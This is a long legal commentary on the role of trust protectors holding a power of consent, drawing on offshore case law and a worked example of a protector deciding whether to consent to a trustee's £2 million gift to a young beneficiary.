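Ruth must then weigh the relevant considerations, such as Tom's maturity, his relatives' needs and the tax bill, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as her dislike of his mother. The trustee's opinion is also relevant, and she should give it more weight on matters the trustee understands better than she does, such as the trust's investments. But if she consents only because the trustee is reasonable, she is performing only the narrow role.

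Ruth has to reach her own decision in good faith. According to Gloster's record of the argument, counsel for the daughter's branch in Bermuda accepted that protectors must act rationally and do what they consider best for the beneficiaries. This standard is partly subjective, so Ruth does not breach her duty merely because another sensible protector would have decided differently.

A protector who has doubts should explain them before she refuses consent. Sir Michael wrote that a protector "is not confined to a simple yes or no", and Briggs and Richards say that trustees and protectors both have a duty to seek common ground. The trustee may change the proposal or satisfy her with an explanation. The trustee must also consider her objections, which are relevant to its own decision.

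Carey Olsen's *A v C [2026] UKPC 11* (2026) advises trustees in Guernsey to involve protectors early, send them drafts and minutes, and ask for their views before positions become fixed. This is sensible, but a protector who has spent months helping to shape a plan may find it hard to judge the finished version independently. When the formal request arrives, Ruth should still ask herself whether the gift is good for the family, even if the trustee has accepted several of her suggestions.

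A protector would be wise to write down his reasons, although the Privy Council did not say that he must. Sir Michael's list of useful documents includes former protectors' minutes and papers that reveal their thinking, which a successor can read only if someone kept them. A written record also helps if a relative later accuses the protector of acting out of spite. The Guernsey trustees who wanted to sell the family's finest jewel failed to get a blessing because they could not show when they had decided to sell. A protector who recorded only his refusal could find it just as hard to defend his decision.

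### Suggestions and ultimatums

Sir Michael did not allow a protector to insist on one particular decision. The adult grandchildren accused Rysaffe of doing this in its email of 15 September 2020, which set out specific distributions it would accept. Sir Michael agreed that the email would have been improper if it had said, expressly or by necessary implication, that Rysaffe would accept nothing else. But he read it as a suggestion, because Rysaffe also acknowledged in it that the trustees had to decide.

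Rysaffe's later consent to a very different division is good evidence of its intentions, but the trustees could not have known about it when they read the email. A protector who refuses one plan and then names another puts pressure on the trustee, even if he writes politely. Ruth can reduce the pressure by explaining her objection instead of naming a figure. A trustee who is told that she would agree to £500,000 may reasonably suspect that she will refuse any other figure. If she says instead that she fears Tom will spend £2 million within a year, the trustee can consider paying by instalments, buying the house itself or giving him less.

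The ban on dictating is harder to apply when the trustee has few options. Under the Bermudian deed, the trustees need consent both to vote the family company's shares and to abstain. Suppose the shareholders have to vote on a merger that the protector honestly believes would be disastrous. He might refuse consent to a vote in favour and to an abstention, leaving the trustees with only a vote against. It would be strange to call this improper when he has judged each option on its merits. The ban makes more sense if it prevents a protector from refusing acceptable proposals to get the one he prefers.

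Briggs and Richards quote Sir Michael's ban, but their own example of misuse is a veto used to pressure the trustees over another matter. Ruth would do that if she held up Tom's gift until the trustee dismissed an investment manager. She would also act improperly if she made her consent conditional on Tom's new business employing her son, because she would be using her power to benefit her own family. But the two judges do not say whether she may hold out for a smaller gift to Tom. The Jersey ruling is still the main authority on that question.

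### The settlor's wishes are not orders

A protector who is an old friend of the settlor may feel obliged to see his friend's wishes carried out. In the *A and B Trusts* case of 2012, beneficiaries asked the Royal Court of Jersey to remove a protector who took this view. He said in evidence that he understood his duty to act in the beneficiaries' best interests, and that he wanted the trustees to follow the settlors' wishes only "broadly", with regard to changing circumstances. But he also thought he had a duty to ensure that the trustees followed those wishes in principle.

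The judge, Howard Page, held that it was not the protector's job to insist that the trustees obey the settlor's letter of wishes. The settlor cannot insist on this himself, so a protector cannot do so on his behalf. The most a protector has to do about the wishes is try to see that the trustees properly consider them.

The protector's mistake affected how he behaved. Mondaq's *Clarity on the scope of a trust protectors responsibilities* reports that he managed some aspects of the trusts too actively and neglected other duties. His relationship with the beneficiaries who brought the case had broken down beyond repair, and the overwhelming majority of the other adult beneficiaries also wanted him to go. The court removed him, and Bedell Cristin's *Litigation Judgment Summary* (2013) notes that it applied the established grounds for removing a trustee. Walkers' *Removal of a protector* (2025)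 reports that the Royal Court of Guernsey confirmed its power to remove fiduciaries who obstruct the proper administration of a trust.

Gloster saw support for the narrow role in Page's judgment. She took him to mean that a protector has done his job once the trustees have considered the settlor's wishes. Briggs and Richards disagreed, because Page was describing only what a protector must do about those wishes. In the same passage he said that the protector's paramount duty is to the beneficiaries, and that duty can require him to judge whether a proposal is good for them.

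Some accounts of the protector's role come close to treating the protector as the settlor's agent. In Bermuda, counsel for the daughter's branch argued that protectors were there to block plans they did not believe conformed to the settlors' wishes. Even Briggs and Richards wrote of protecting "the beneficiaries and the settlor" from decisions that depart too far from the family's expectations, although they held that a protector must not serve the settlor's interests. These remarks are consistent with Page's ruling only if the protector treats the settlor's wishes as evidence of what would be good for the beneficiaries.

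Suppose the settlor wrote a letter asking the trustee not to give Tom a large sum before he was thirty. Ruth may refuse consent if she agrees that a 21-year-old is likely to waste £2 million. If she has watched Tom run a successful business for three years and thinks the settlor misjudged him, she should not refuse just because the letter says thirty. She may still ask the trustee why it has departed from the letter, as Rysaffe did.

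### A good proposal that is not the best

Suppose Ruth decides that the £2 million would do Tom good, but thinks £500,000 would be better for him and for the family. Sir Michael said that in such a case the protector may often find that he should consent, because choosing the gift is the trustee's job and the protector's discretion "lies within a narrower compass".

Gloster found it puzzling that Sir Michael had partly subordinated the protector's judgment to the trustee's. She thought this "wholly inconsistent" with the wide role, because a protector with a judgment of his own should refuse any proposal he thinks second-best.

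In making this objection, Ruth overlooks what happens if she refuses the £2 million. She cannot give Tom £500,000 instead, so he gets nothing unless the trustee makes another proposal. So even if she thinks only of the beneficiaries, she should compare the gift with what is likely to happen if she refuses it, not with the gift she would have made herself.

But this does not always lead to consent. Suppose Ruth scores the possible outcomes by how good they are for the family: 0 for no gift, 6 for the £2 million gift and 10 for a £500,000 gift. She thinks that if she refuses, the trustee will come back with £500,000 with probability *p*, and otherwise Tom will get nothing. Refusing is then worth 10*p* on average, compared with 6 for consenting, so she would do better for the family by refusing if *p* is above 60%, and should consent if it is below.

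Sir Michael's conclusion therefore also depends on the ban on dictating. If Ruth finds the £2 million gift acceptable and refuses it only because she expects the trustee to give in, she is using her veto to choose the amount, which is the trustee's job. She can argue for a smaller gift, but if the trustee considers her suggestion and keeps to £2 million, she has to decide whether that gift is acceptable. On this view, Gloster was right that a protector who simply pursued the best result would sometimes refuse a good proposal. But Sir Michael did not contradict himself, because a protector can judge for himself whether a proposal is acceptable without having the power to choose the best one.

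The rule is still difficult to enforce, because perhaps only Ruth knows whether "I think £2 million is too much for him" is an honest objection to the gift or an attempt to start a negotiation.

Briggs and Richards did not settle the matter. They quoted the "narrower compass" passage in full without adopting or criticising it. Two of their own remarks suggest that a protector should have a real objection before he refuses. They said a protector with the wide role is there to prevent a major transaction that he considers "an inappropriate exercise of the trustees' powers". They also gave the example of lawful decisions that "stray unacceptably far" from the family's general expectations. Neither description fits a gift that is good but could be better.

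However, they made the first remark while discussing deadlock and the second while discussing the word "protector", so neither is a considered ruling on deference. When they summarised the limits on the protectors' veto, they listed the fiduciary duties and a professional's duty of care, but not a duty to accept the trustee's second-best proposal. A protector who refused such a proposal could argue that the deed required his consent and that he had honestly judged the proposal not good enough. On the Board's reasoning, the other side would have to show that the refusal was irrational or for an improper purpose, not just that the proposal was good.

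Lawyers have read Sir Michael's passage in slightly different ways. Bedell Cristin, the firm that represented Rysaffe, wrote that a protector might often find itself "having to consent" to a decision it would not have made, which makes deference sound more like a duty than Sir Michael did. WTLR's summary includes the ban on dictating but omits his remark about consenting to a less beneficial decision. Carey Olsen wrote in 2021 that the protector's question is whether the proposal is for the benefit of the beneficiaries, even if he might have decided differently.

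Carey Olsen's question is useful only if "benefit" means more than receiving money. Almost any payment benefits the recipient in that narrow sense, so a protector applying it would approve nearly everything. Sir Michael cannot have meant that, since he thought a protector should be able to refuse a large sum to a young grandchild who had asked for it. The protector has to consider whether the money would really help the recipient and whether the cost to the other beneficiaries is acceptable.

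After the Privy Council's ruling, Carey Olsen described the result as a "practical middle road" that avoids unnecessary duplication and does not give protectors a trustee's burden of decision-making. That is right in that Ruth does not have to work out and rank every possible gift to Tom. But the Board expected little delay because trustees would consult protectors as proposals developed, not because protectors would have less to judge. If trustees propose dividing several billion pounds between two branches of a family, a protector may need to do almost as much work as they did to decide whether the division is acceptable.

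The protectors in Bermuda would have a stronger objection to such a division than Ruth has to Tom's gift, because they regard the trustees' two-to-one starting point as unfair. If they still think so when the trustees present a detailed plan, they can refuse consent even on Sir Michael's more deferential account of their role. But they could not properly refuse a division they thought fair merely because they would have given the daughter's family a few per cent more. Nor could they properly announce that they would accept only equal shares.

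## What happens if the trustee and the protector still disagree?

Suppose Ruth has heard the trustee's explanation, the trustee has considered her objections, and she still refuses to consent to the £2 million gift to Tom. The trustee can drop the gift or propose a different one. To make the gift anyway, it needs a judge's help, and its chances depend on why Ruth refused. A judge can set aside a refusal that is irrational, self-interested or made for an improper purpose, and can remove a protector who is unfit for the office. If Ruth and the trustee are both being reasonable, it is doubtful whether a judge can do anything.

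### When the refusal is flawed

Gloster quotes Sir Michael Birt, who wrote in the case about the Piedmont and Riviera trusts that a trustee may ask the court to overturn a veto that is "irrational or otherwise legally flawed". The court can also intervene when the protector has no fiduciary duties. In the 2013 Bermudian case about trust accounts, the deed freed the protector from liability for anything short of fraud or dishonesty. Briggs and Richards note that the court referred to textbooks according to which judges can still intervene when such a protector refuses consent, under their general power to keep trusts working properly.

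A judge reviewing Ruth's refusal applies the rationality test by asking whether a reasonable, properly informed protector could have refused. This doesn't return Ruth to the narrow role, because the judge is testing her refusal rather than the trustee's decision.

Suppose the judge would have let Tom have the money. If Ruth refused because Tom has already gambled away one large gift, her refusal stands, even though the trustee's decision was reasonable too. If she refused because she had confused Tom with his brother, or because she dislikes his mother, the judge can set her refusal aside.

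A court should defer to a protector like Ruth for the same reason it defers to the trustee, which is that the settlor chose both of them and did not choose the court. Sir Michael used the same point to explain why a protector need not defer to the trustee in the way a court does.

If a court sets aside Ruth's refusal, the trustee still needs her written consent under the deed. She would normally have to decide again, and she might find a good reason to refuse the second time. But if no reasonable protector could refuse, for example where the trustee wants to pay for Tom's urgent surgery, sending the question back would be pointless, and a judge would presumably order her to consent.

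### When both views are reasonable

Sir Michael accepted that a trustee and a protector can reach "rational but opposing decisions", and thought this followed naturally from the settlor's choice to have a protector. Briggs and Richards went a little further, writing that the possibility of deadlock is "deliberately built into the structure". On their account, a protector with the wide role is there to stop major transactions that he considers inappropriate. If judges regularly overrode reasonable refusals, he could only delay those transactions, and a judge whom the settlor did not choose would make the final decision.

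Deadlock is also often less serious than it sounds. If Ruth blocks Tom's gift, the £2 million stays in the trust and the trustee can try again next year. The Bermudian trusts could carry on undivided, as they have for decades. But some family members may need money now, and relatives who have fallen out may badly want to separate their finances. Kawaley objected that the wide role gave no clear way to resolve a deadlock, whereas under the narrow role a judge could end it by ruling whether the trustees' proposal was lawful.

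The Board's main answer was that trustees and protectors both have a duty to seek common ground. Neither may simply refuse to talk, and a protector who won't discuss a proposal gives the trustee an argument that his refusal of consent is flawed. The duty cannot require them to agree, because the protector would then have no veto. The Board expected most disputes to end in agreement but thought the Bermudian one might not. It did not decide what a court could do if the two sides still disagreed. It quoted a passage in which Sir Michael left open "the possibility of recourse to the court" if a complete deadlock was causing the beneficiaries real damage, but did not comment on it.

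### Two cases in which Jersey judges considered missing consent

In November 2024 the Royal Court of Jersey dealt with a refusal in *Representation of Summit Services*. Holland and Walton, of the law firm Stewarts, report that the family trusts were worth about £75 million, mostly in property and cash. The settlor had four sons and died in 1991. The court had already approved an unequal division between the sons' families, in line with the settlor's wishes. The three branches of one family, called H, J and K, could not agree on how to divide that family's share.

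H and J wanted the trustee to follow what they said were their late father's wishes, under which K and her family would get a fixed £1.8 million and H and J would split the rest. They also relied on the customs of the family's country of origin. K wanted equal shares. The trustee consulted everyone, decided that the customs deserved no real weight and chose an equal three-way division. The protector, a company run by the son of one of the settlor's friends, refused consent.

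The court blessed the equal division. In a written outline of its argument, the trustee had also asked the court to consider whether the protector's refusal was proper, and either to order the protector to consent or to give directions to break the deadlock. The court declined to do either, citing the principle that judges do not take over a fiduciary's decisions. The trustee had made no formal application about the refusal, which may also have mattered.

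The judges did criticise the protector. They saw little sign that it understood its role was to review the trustee's decision, not make its own. They thought its director had relied heavily on the views of his father, the previous protector, and that family loyalty might have clouded his judgment. Collas Crill's *In the representation of Summit Services* adds that the court encouraged the protector to reconsider. The protector's lawyer had already promised that the protector would consider any comments carefully.

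The two law firms describe the court's guidance differently. Collas Crill says the court told the protector to assess whether the trustee's decision was reasonable, which sounds like the narrow role. Holland and Walton say it told the protector to evaluate whether the decision was in the best interests of the beneficiaries as a whole, which sounds more like the wide role. The court had deliberately left the choice between the roles to the Privy Council. Since the Privy Council's ruling, only the second description suits an ordinary consent clause. Even that description needs care, because a protector may approve a payment that benefits one person and leaves less for everyone else.

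The court's most important remark for future deadlocks was that, even when a protector has done his job properly, it could order him and the trustee to hold further discussions, or break the deadlock by telling him how to use his power. Sir Michael had said only that it might be arguable that the court had such a power. The *Summit Services* remark is weak authority, however, because the court made no such order. It also fits badly with the court's reason for refusing to intervene, which was that judges should not take over a fiduciary's decision. It is hard to see why they could do so once he has decided properly.

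In the *B Trust* case, the same court did let a trustee pay £50,000 without the protectors' consent. But the trustee could not safely show those protectors its evidence, so they had not refused. The case shows that a court will sometimes dispense with a consent that a deed requires, but it does not support overriding protectors who have seen the evidence and refused.

### Could a court treat them like divided executors?

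Sir Michael's suggestion that a court might break a deadlock relied on his own earlier judgment in *Garnham v PC and Others* (Birt, 2012). The case concerned a dead businessman's estate, whose five executors disagreed. A company belonging to two of them, both sons of the businessman, might have owed the estate about £10 million. The sons said that their father had meant the money as a gift. They wanted to transfer the claim to a trust company that was entitled to 99% of what remained in the estate, so that it could decide whether to pursue the debt. One daughter wanted the executors to keep the claim. The other two executors, another daughter and a solicitor, were neutral and asked the court to decide.

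The executors had to act unanimously. The daughter who objected argued that without unanimity they had not used their power to hand over the claim, and that a judge could interfere only if no reasonable executors would have held back. The court rejected this. It reasoned that the executors were divided and had made no decision for or against the transfer, so the court could make its own decision in the beneficiaries' interests. It ordered the transfer, partly because the administration of the estate had already taken nine years and cost more than $10 million.

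The comparison with a protector fails here because executors share one power, and when they disagree nobody has exercised it. A trustee and a protector have separate powers, so when Ruth refuses consent, both have made their decisions. Two of the five executors had also in effect handed their decision to the court, which Ruth has not done.

The court in *Garnham* also drew on *Cowan v Scargill*, a dispute over a miners' pension scheme. The National Coal Board and the miners' union had each appointed five of the ten trustees. The union's leader, Arthur Scargill, argued that the equal numbers showed that the scheme was designed to allow deadlock and that the court should not intervene. The judge saw nothing in this to limit the court's powers, although he did not need to decide the point.

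Scargill's argument resembles what Briggs and Richards said about protectors, but Briggs and Richards had a better basis for it. Ten trustees who must manage a pension fund together have a common job, and the scheme fails if they cannot do it. A protector's job includes blocking a trustee's proposals, so the trust is working as the settlor arranged when he blocks one.

A court would have a stronger reason to intervene if it would be unlawful for the trustee to do nothing. In two Canadian cases that *Garnham* discusses, executors disagreed about whether to sell shares or keep them. They had to do one or the other, and in one case the judge spoke of casting "the deciding vote". Tom's gift is different, because the trustee can properly leave the money where it is. But under the Bermudian deed, the trustees need the protectors' consent both to vote the family company's shares and to refrain from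 voting. If the protectors refused every option before a shareholders' meeting, the trustees would break the deed whatever they did, and someone would have to choose for them.

### Could the trustee hand its decision to the court?

The UK Supreme Court approved *Garnham* in 2020 in *Children's Investment Fund Foundation v Attorney General*, whose facts are closer to a protector's veto. A married couple had founded a large charity. After their marriage failed, the charity's trustees considered a grant of $360 million to a new charity run by the wife. Because of conflicts of interest, the trustees surrendered the decision to a judge, who concluded that the grant was in the charity's interests. Company law also required the approval of the charity's members, and only one member was free of a conflict. The Supreme Court held that he was a fiduciary and ordered him to vote for the grant. The majority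 reasoned that once a court had decided what was best for the charity, he could not properly vote the other way.

When a judge blesses a trustee's plan, he finds only that it is reasonable. Other reasonable views remain possible, so the blessing does not put a protector in that member's position. If the trustee instead surrendered its discretion to the judge, he would decide for himself what was best for the beneficiaries. The trustee could then argue that Ruth, as a fiduciary, had to accept the judge's conclusion.

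There are several difficulties with surrendering the decision to the court. Under the Jersey test, which Campbell quotes, a court accepts a surrender only for a good reason, most obviously that the trustees are honestly deadlocked among themselves or have a conflict of interest. The Jersey Court of Appeal has called surrender a last resort. A trustee that has decided on Tom's gift and lacks only Ruth's consent fits neither description. It can also surrender only the power it has, which is to pay Tom if Ruth agrees. And the settlor of a family trust chose Ruth to judge what is good for the family, so it would be odd if the trustee could get round her by passing its own decision to the court.

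The route is much safer if Ruth surrenders her discretion too, because the judge can then decide the whole question. A trustee and protector who respect each other and want to avoid a long, costly stalemate might agree to do this, but neither can force the other to.

### Could the court give the trustee a new power?

Legislation may offer another way to resolve the disagreement. Under section 57 of the English Trustee Act 1925, a court can give trustees a power they lack if it considers a particular transaction expedient. Section 47 of Bermuda's Trustee Act 1975 and article 47(3) of the Jersey trusts law contain similar provisions. A trustee could argue that it lacks the power to act without the protector's consent, and ask the court to grant that power.

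The argument is stronger for some transactions than for others. The English section covers the management and administration of trust property, and judges have held that they cannot use it to rearrange the beneficiaries' entitlements. It might therefore help a trustee that wants to sell shares, but probably not one that wants to give Tom £2 million or divide a fund between two branches of a family. The Jersey provision has much the same limit. The Bermudian section is wider because it covers any transaction concerning the trust property.

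It is also debatable whether a trustee lacks a power that it could use with the protector's consent. Parliament was mainly concerned with old or badly drafted deeds that left out something useful, whereas a consent clause is included deliberately. Even if the court could bypass the clause, the judge would have to explain why it was expedient to remove a safeguard just when the protector was using it.

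### What the protector can do

The protector may be able to end the deadlock without a court. Under the Bermudian deed, the protectors can waive the need for their consent to a single decision, or resign. If nobody holds the office, the requirement for consent lapses until somebody does. A protector who thinks a plan is mediocre, but believes years of deadlock would be worse for the family, could therefore step aside without endorsing it. He must still act as a fiduciary when he does so. If he is convinced the plan would harm the beneficiaries, he shouldn't waive the need for his consent merely to escape an argument.

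The protectors in that case can also replace the trustees in an emergency, and the deed lets them decide what counts as one. They might treat a long disagreement as an emergency and appoint trustees who share their views. That would probably be an improper use of the power, whose purpose is to keep the assets safe and the trust running. If it were allowed, the protectors could effectively choose what the trust does, as well as refuse consent to the trustees' proposals.

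### When the protector is unfit

In August 2025, in *Bernheim v Krummenacher*, the Royal Court of Guernsey removed two protectors of the Billevese Trust, which held about $325 million. The beneficiary who wanted them removed had been the trust's life tenant and only discretionary beneficiary since the death of her grandmother, who created it. The fullest account of the case is *Trusts: When protectors fail* by Andrew Peedom (2026), whose law firm represented her.

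The trust's board of protectors had two classes. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, all the protectors had equal votes, but the beneficiary could remove only those in Class B. The Class A protectors were former business associates of her grandfather. They also sat on the committee that supervised the trust's investments, and had resolved to be paid 0.1% of the fund, or roughly $325,000 at its 2023 value.

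The trustee wanted to reorganise the trust to suit the beneficiary and save administration costs. Its plan included replacing the investment managers, in whom one of the Class A protectors had a personal financial interest. The beneficiary and the Class B protectors supported the plan, but the Class A protectors opposed it. They refused to attend a protectors' meeting unless the trustee first guaranteed that the existing managers would keep managing some of the assets.

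The court held that the protectors' refusal to attend had obstructed the administration of the trust. They had failed to recognise a conflict between their own interests and their duty, which showed at the very least that they misunderstood their role. They had also dismissed the beneficiary's concerns about their dealings with her estranged relatives. The court did not need to choose between the wide and narrow roles to reach these conclusions, because a protector must put the beneficiaries first in either role.

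The two men had offered to leave before the trial, but only if they could choose a replacement. The court pointed out that they could have stepped down without accepting any of the allegations, and it appointed an experienced professional in their place. The parties then agreed that the two men should pay the beneficiary's costs and lose their usual right to recover their own expenses from the trust.

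A court can remove a protector without finding misconduct. As with a trustee, it asks whether keeping him in office would prevent the trust from being run properly for its beneficiaries. This test puts honest protectors at risk, because a trustee frustrated by a reasonable refusal might argue that the refusal itself prevents the trust from being run properly, and ask for a new protector.

A court should reject this argument if disagreement is the only complaint, since otherwise a protector could use his veto only until someone objected. The facts of *Billevese* were also unusually favourable to removal. There was one beneficiary, and the deed put her interests above those of anyone else who might benefit, so her loss of confidence mattered a great deal. In the Bermudian dispute, one branch of the family wants the plan and the other opposes it. Removing the protectors because the first branch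 has lost confidence in them would mean taking its side.

Replacing the protector may not produce consent, because the new protector has to form his own view and may dislike the plan as much as the old one did. This matters less where, as in Guernsey, the old protectors' objections came largely from their own interests.

### Can a protector ask the court to bless a refusal?

A protector who expects a lawsuit may want a judge's approval, known as a blessing, before he refuses. In *X Trusts* (2026), which is unrelated to the Bermudian case of the same name, the Guernsey court showed that protectors can seek a blessing for at least some decisions. Bedell Cristin's *Royal Court of Guernsey blesses "onshoring" of trusts for non-financial benefit* (2026) describes trusts worth about £192 million, with a company as protector. The beneficiaries lived in the United Kingdom and asked the protector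 to replace the Guernsey trustees with a British one, so that the trusts would pay British tax.

*Guernsey Royal Court blesses decision to onshore trusts to pay more tax* (2026), by Ogier, the firm that advised the protector, reports projections that the fund would grow to £82 billion by 2134 if it stayed offshore and run out by then if it moved. All the adult beneficiaries still wanted the move, because they felt they ought to pay tax where they lived and found the offshore trusts embarrassing.

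The court first held that the protector could use a procedure designed for trustees, because the power to appoint and remove trustees was fiduciary. It then applied the usual test for a blessing and approved the decision, although the protector had a conflict of interest.

The protector had a plain conflict of interest, since most of its directors were beneficiaries or their partners. It had taken advice from a senior barrister, asked its two independent directors to probe the proposal, and involved a separate lawyer for children and unborn descendants from the start. *Protector’s decision to onshore trusts to pay more taxes blessed by Guernsey*, by Mourant, which represented those descendants, confirms that the court thought these steps sufficient. This protector differed sharply from the Class A protectors in *Billevese*. A conflict of interest need not disqualify a protector that admits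 it and lets others test its reasoning.

The protector in this case was using its own power to change the trustees, not refusing consent to something the trustees wanted. But the court's reason for hearing the application applies equally to a fiduciary's power of consent, so a protector should in principle be able to ask the court for its blessing before refusing consent. The refusal would have to be momentous. Ruth's objection to Tom's gift might not qualify, whereas a veto over the division of several billion pounds surely would.

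Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse?* (2026) predicts that such applications will remain rare. Few vetoes are momentous, and the trustee may well oppose the application to defend its own decision, exposing the protector to legal costs and reputational damage. If a protector agrees to a momentous plan and enough money is at stake, the firm expects him to consent on condition that the trustee gets the plan blessed, and then to join the trustee's application or rely on it. Trustees would probably apply in such cases anyway, so the firm does not expect protectors' own applications to increase. This condition seems proper because it concerns the decision for which the trustee wants consent. But the protector still has to judge the merits himself, since the court will tell him only that the plan is reasonable.

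A court's blessing of a refusal would shield the protector from some later claims but would not end the disagreement. In the Bermudian case, a judge could bless both the trustees' plan and the protectors' refusal, because reasonable people could reach either decision. The trustees would then have the court's approval for a division they still could not carry out.

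## Where does the ruling apply, and can a trust deed choose differently?

The stalemate in the Bermudian case is possible because the protectors have the wide role. Whether protectors elsewhere have the same role depends partly on how much weight their courts give to a Privy Council ruling. Rose (2026), one of the five judges on the appeal, said in a lecture the following month that the Privy Council's nature and history raise "novel issues" about precedent, the doctrine that judges follow the decisions of higher courts.

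### The ruling's force in five places

The ruling binds every court in Bermuda, because the appeal came from there. It also settles the role of the protectors in all the family's trusts that have them, although English law governs some of these trusts and Jersey law governs one. Briggs and Richards did not suggest that the three laws gave different answers. They relied on general rules for interpreting documents, taken mainly from English cases.

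The ruling does not bind English judges because, as Neuberger (2016) explained in *Willers v Joyce*, the Privy Council is not a court of any part of the United Kingdom. But most of its judges usually also sit in the UK Supreme Court, and English courts normally follow its decisions unless a higher English court has decided otherwise. When someone asks the Privy Council to reject an English appeal decision on a point of English law, it can direct English courts to follow its new ruling. Briggs and Richards gave no such direction, but they had no English appeal decision to reject. The only English ruling on the two roles was Master Shuman's in *PTNZ v AS*, which they do not mention and which also favoured the wide role. An English judge could still choose the narrow role for an ordinary consent clause, but would need a very good reason.

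The ruling changes little in Jersey, where Sir Michael Birt had already decided in the Piedmont case that protectors have the wide role. Anyone who wanted the Jersey courts to abandon his decision might eventually have to persuade the Privy Council, which is also Jersey's final court of appeal.

In Guernsey the question is still formally open. Walkers explain that in the *Billevese* case of August 2025, the Royal Court declined to choose between the two roles because it could decide whether to remove the protectors without doing so. The Privy Council's later ruling does not bind the Guernsey courts. According to *Binding Precedent In The Channel Islands*, they must follow Privy Council decisions on appeals from Guernsey, but decisions on appeals from elsewhere are only persuasive.

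Even so, Walkers' *Consent as control* (2026) advises Guernsey trustees that they may now assume an ordinary consent clause gives the protector the wide role. Carey Olsen agree that Guernsey law was probably heading that way. They also cite Guernsey's 2007 trusts statute, under which holding a power of consent or giving consent doesn't by itself make someone a trustee. This answers the objection that the wide role turns a protector into a co-trustee, but it applies equally to the narrow role. A better reason to expect the wide role is that Guernsey judges usually give weight to Jersey decisions, and the Jersey court and the Privy Council now agree on that role.

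The Cayman courts had not decided the question when Walkers surveyed the offshore jurisdictions in March 2026. Lawyers differ on how binding the ruling is there. Maples' *Standing Decisions and Privy Precedents* (2024), a guide to the law of the British Virgin Islands, states that a Privy Council decision binds courts in other places that send appeals to London, if the same point of law arises. The legal publisher ThoughtLeaders4 quotes a Cayman judge who said only that Privy Council decisions "on appeals from the Cayman Islands" bind the judges who first hear a case. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a Cayman dispute could be appealed to the Privy Council anyway.

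By early December 2026 no court appears to have published a judgment that applies, distinguishes or doubts the ruling. That is weak evidence that everyone accepts the ruling, because trust disputes are slow and judges often hear them in private. The Bermudian trustees, for example, waited more than five years for a final answer to their summons.

### Deeds and protectors that the ruling does not cover

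A court that follows the ruling still has to interpret the deed in front of it. Pensions Barrister's *An interesting (but not important) trust case* (2026) tells pension lawyers that the judgment need not go "straight to the top of the reading pile", because it concerned a specialised kind of offshore trust and the answer depended on the trust's wording.

This is fair about the result but a little too dismissive of the reasoning. Briggs and Richards took much of their approach to trust deeds from a 2018 Supreme Court case about a pension scheme, and they used leases to show what a consent requirement normally means. If a pension deed requires someone's consent without saying when he may refuse it, a judge could reasonably start, as they did, by asking what limits the deed places on him.

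The ruling also does not cover protectors who are not fiduciaries. Mills & Reeve note that protectors historically often held personal powers, which helped the settlor keep control of the trust. Such a protector is unlikely to have the narrow role, because he has fewer duties than the Bermudian protectors, and even they may refuse a rational proposal. In the 2013 case about trust accounts, the court still required such a protector to act in the beneficiaries' interests, but it is unclear how far that requirement would limit his power to refuse a payment of capital.

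Collas Crill's *Mind the gap* (2026) suggests that protectors with the wide role will be fiduciaries by default. The Privy Council did not decide this, because everyone in the case agreed that the protectors were fiduciaries. A settlor who wants her protector to owe fiduciary duties should say so in the deed.

Since the ruling, some families have wanted the protector to have a personal power to refuse consent for any reason, according to Macfarlanes' *The role of the protector*. The firm, which represented the branch that argued for the narrow role, warns that there may be nothing anyone can do if the protector misuses it. It thinks such a power might suit a settlor who acts as protector himself, but that for most families it would create a worse problem than the one it solved.

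### Writing the protector's role into the deed

A settlor may give the protector either role or a different one, and a Cayman judge approved an express choice two years before the ruling. *In the matter of the B Trust* (Kawaley, 2024), which is unrelated to the Jersey case of the same name, concerned a trustee that wanted to move a trust's assets into a new trust with simpler terms. The old terms were so cumbersome that Kawaley strongly suspected an earlier trustee of making payments that looked proper without checking whether they complied.

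Under the new deed, consent "may be given or withheld in the Protector's discretion", even if the trustee's decision is one a reasonable trustee could make. Kawaley blessed the move and called the clause an "elegant example" of how clearer language can avoid the dispute. Although he had chosen the narrow role for the Bermudian protectors in 2021, he evidently saw no objection to the wide role when a deed plainly conferred it.

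Mishcon de Reya's *Protector powers* (2024) describes this as the first time since the conflicting judgments that a court had accepted drafting as a solution. But nobody opposed the clause. Both adult beneficiaries and the protector, an experienced trust lawyer, supported the application, and Kawaley decided it without an oral hearing.

Other existing trusts can follow the same route if their deeds let the trustee amend the terms or transfer the assets to a new trust. Macfarlanes expect many families to amend or remove their protectors' powers because the wide role will cost more than it is worth, although they give no figures. The Bermudian deed also lets the protectors "restrict" their own powers, so they could perhaps adopt the narrow role themselves. But a trustee that narrowed a protector's role just to push through a plan the protector had blocked would probably be using its power for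 an improper purpose.

**The narrow role.** A new deed can impose the narrow role by stating when the protector has to consent. It is not enough to call him a watchdog, since that word does not tell him what to do about a lawful proposal he dislikes. In invented wording, which no court has tested, the clause might read:

> The Protector must consent if the proposal is within the Trustee's powers, the Trustee has considered it properly, and a reasonable, properly informed trustee could make it. Otherwise the Protector must refuse.

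Under this clause, Ruth would have to consent to the £2 million gift to Tom unless the trustee had overlooked the £400,000 tax charge. Without the words "has considered it properly", a trustee who knew nothing about the tax could still argue that Ruth must consent because a well-informed trustee might make the same gift.

**The wide role.** A settlor who prefers the wide role could write:

> The Protector must decide, as a fiduciary, whether a gift is acceptable for the recipient and the other beneficiaries. The Protector may refuse consent even if a reasonable trustee could make the gift, but must not refuse only because a different gift would be better.

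The first sentence lets Ruth refuse if she believes £2 million would ruin Tom. An ordinary consent clause would probably have the same effect, but express words remove the doubt in Guernsey and the Cayman Islands. Under the second sentence, Ruth must consent if she thinks the gift would do Tom good, even if she thinks £500,000 would be better. The Privy Council left this point open. The Cayman clause has no such sentence, so a protector could argue that the deed allowed her to refuse a good proposal in the hope of a better one.

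Ruth may not want this much responsibility without some protection. Macfarlanes recommend that a deed with the wide role also cover the protector's fees, access to information and liability for mistakes. They add that a settlor may need tax advice, because a protector who helps decide who receives money can affect the trust's tax position, depending on where the protector lives.

**Refusal on stated grounds.** A third clause could limit Ruth to particular objections:

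> The Protector may refuse consent to a gift only if the Protector reasonably believes that:
> (a) the gift is unlawful, or the Trustee has overlooked something important;
> (b) the recipient is likely to waste the gift or come to harm because of it; or
> (c) the gift would leave too little for another beneficiary's foreseeable needs.

Ruth's preference for £500,000 is not on the list, so it would not justify a refusal. Tom's gambling debts might justify one under ground (b). Ground (c) would be harder to use, because £7.6 million would remain in the trust after the gift and the tax. The clause refers to what Ruth "reasonably believes", so a judge would ask whether her belief was reasonable, not whether Tom would waste the money.

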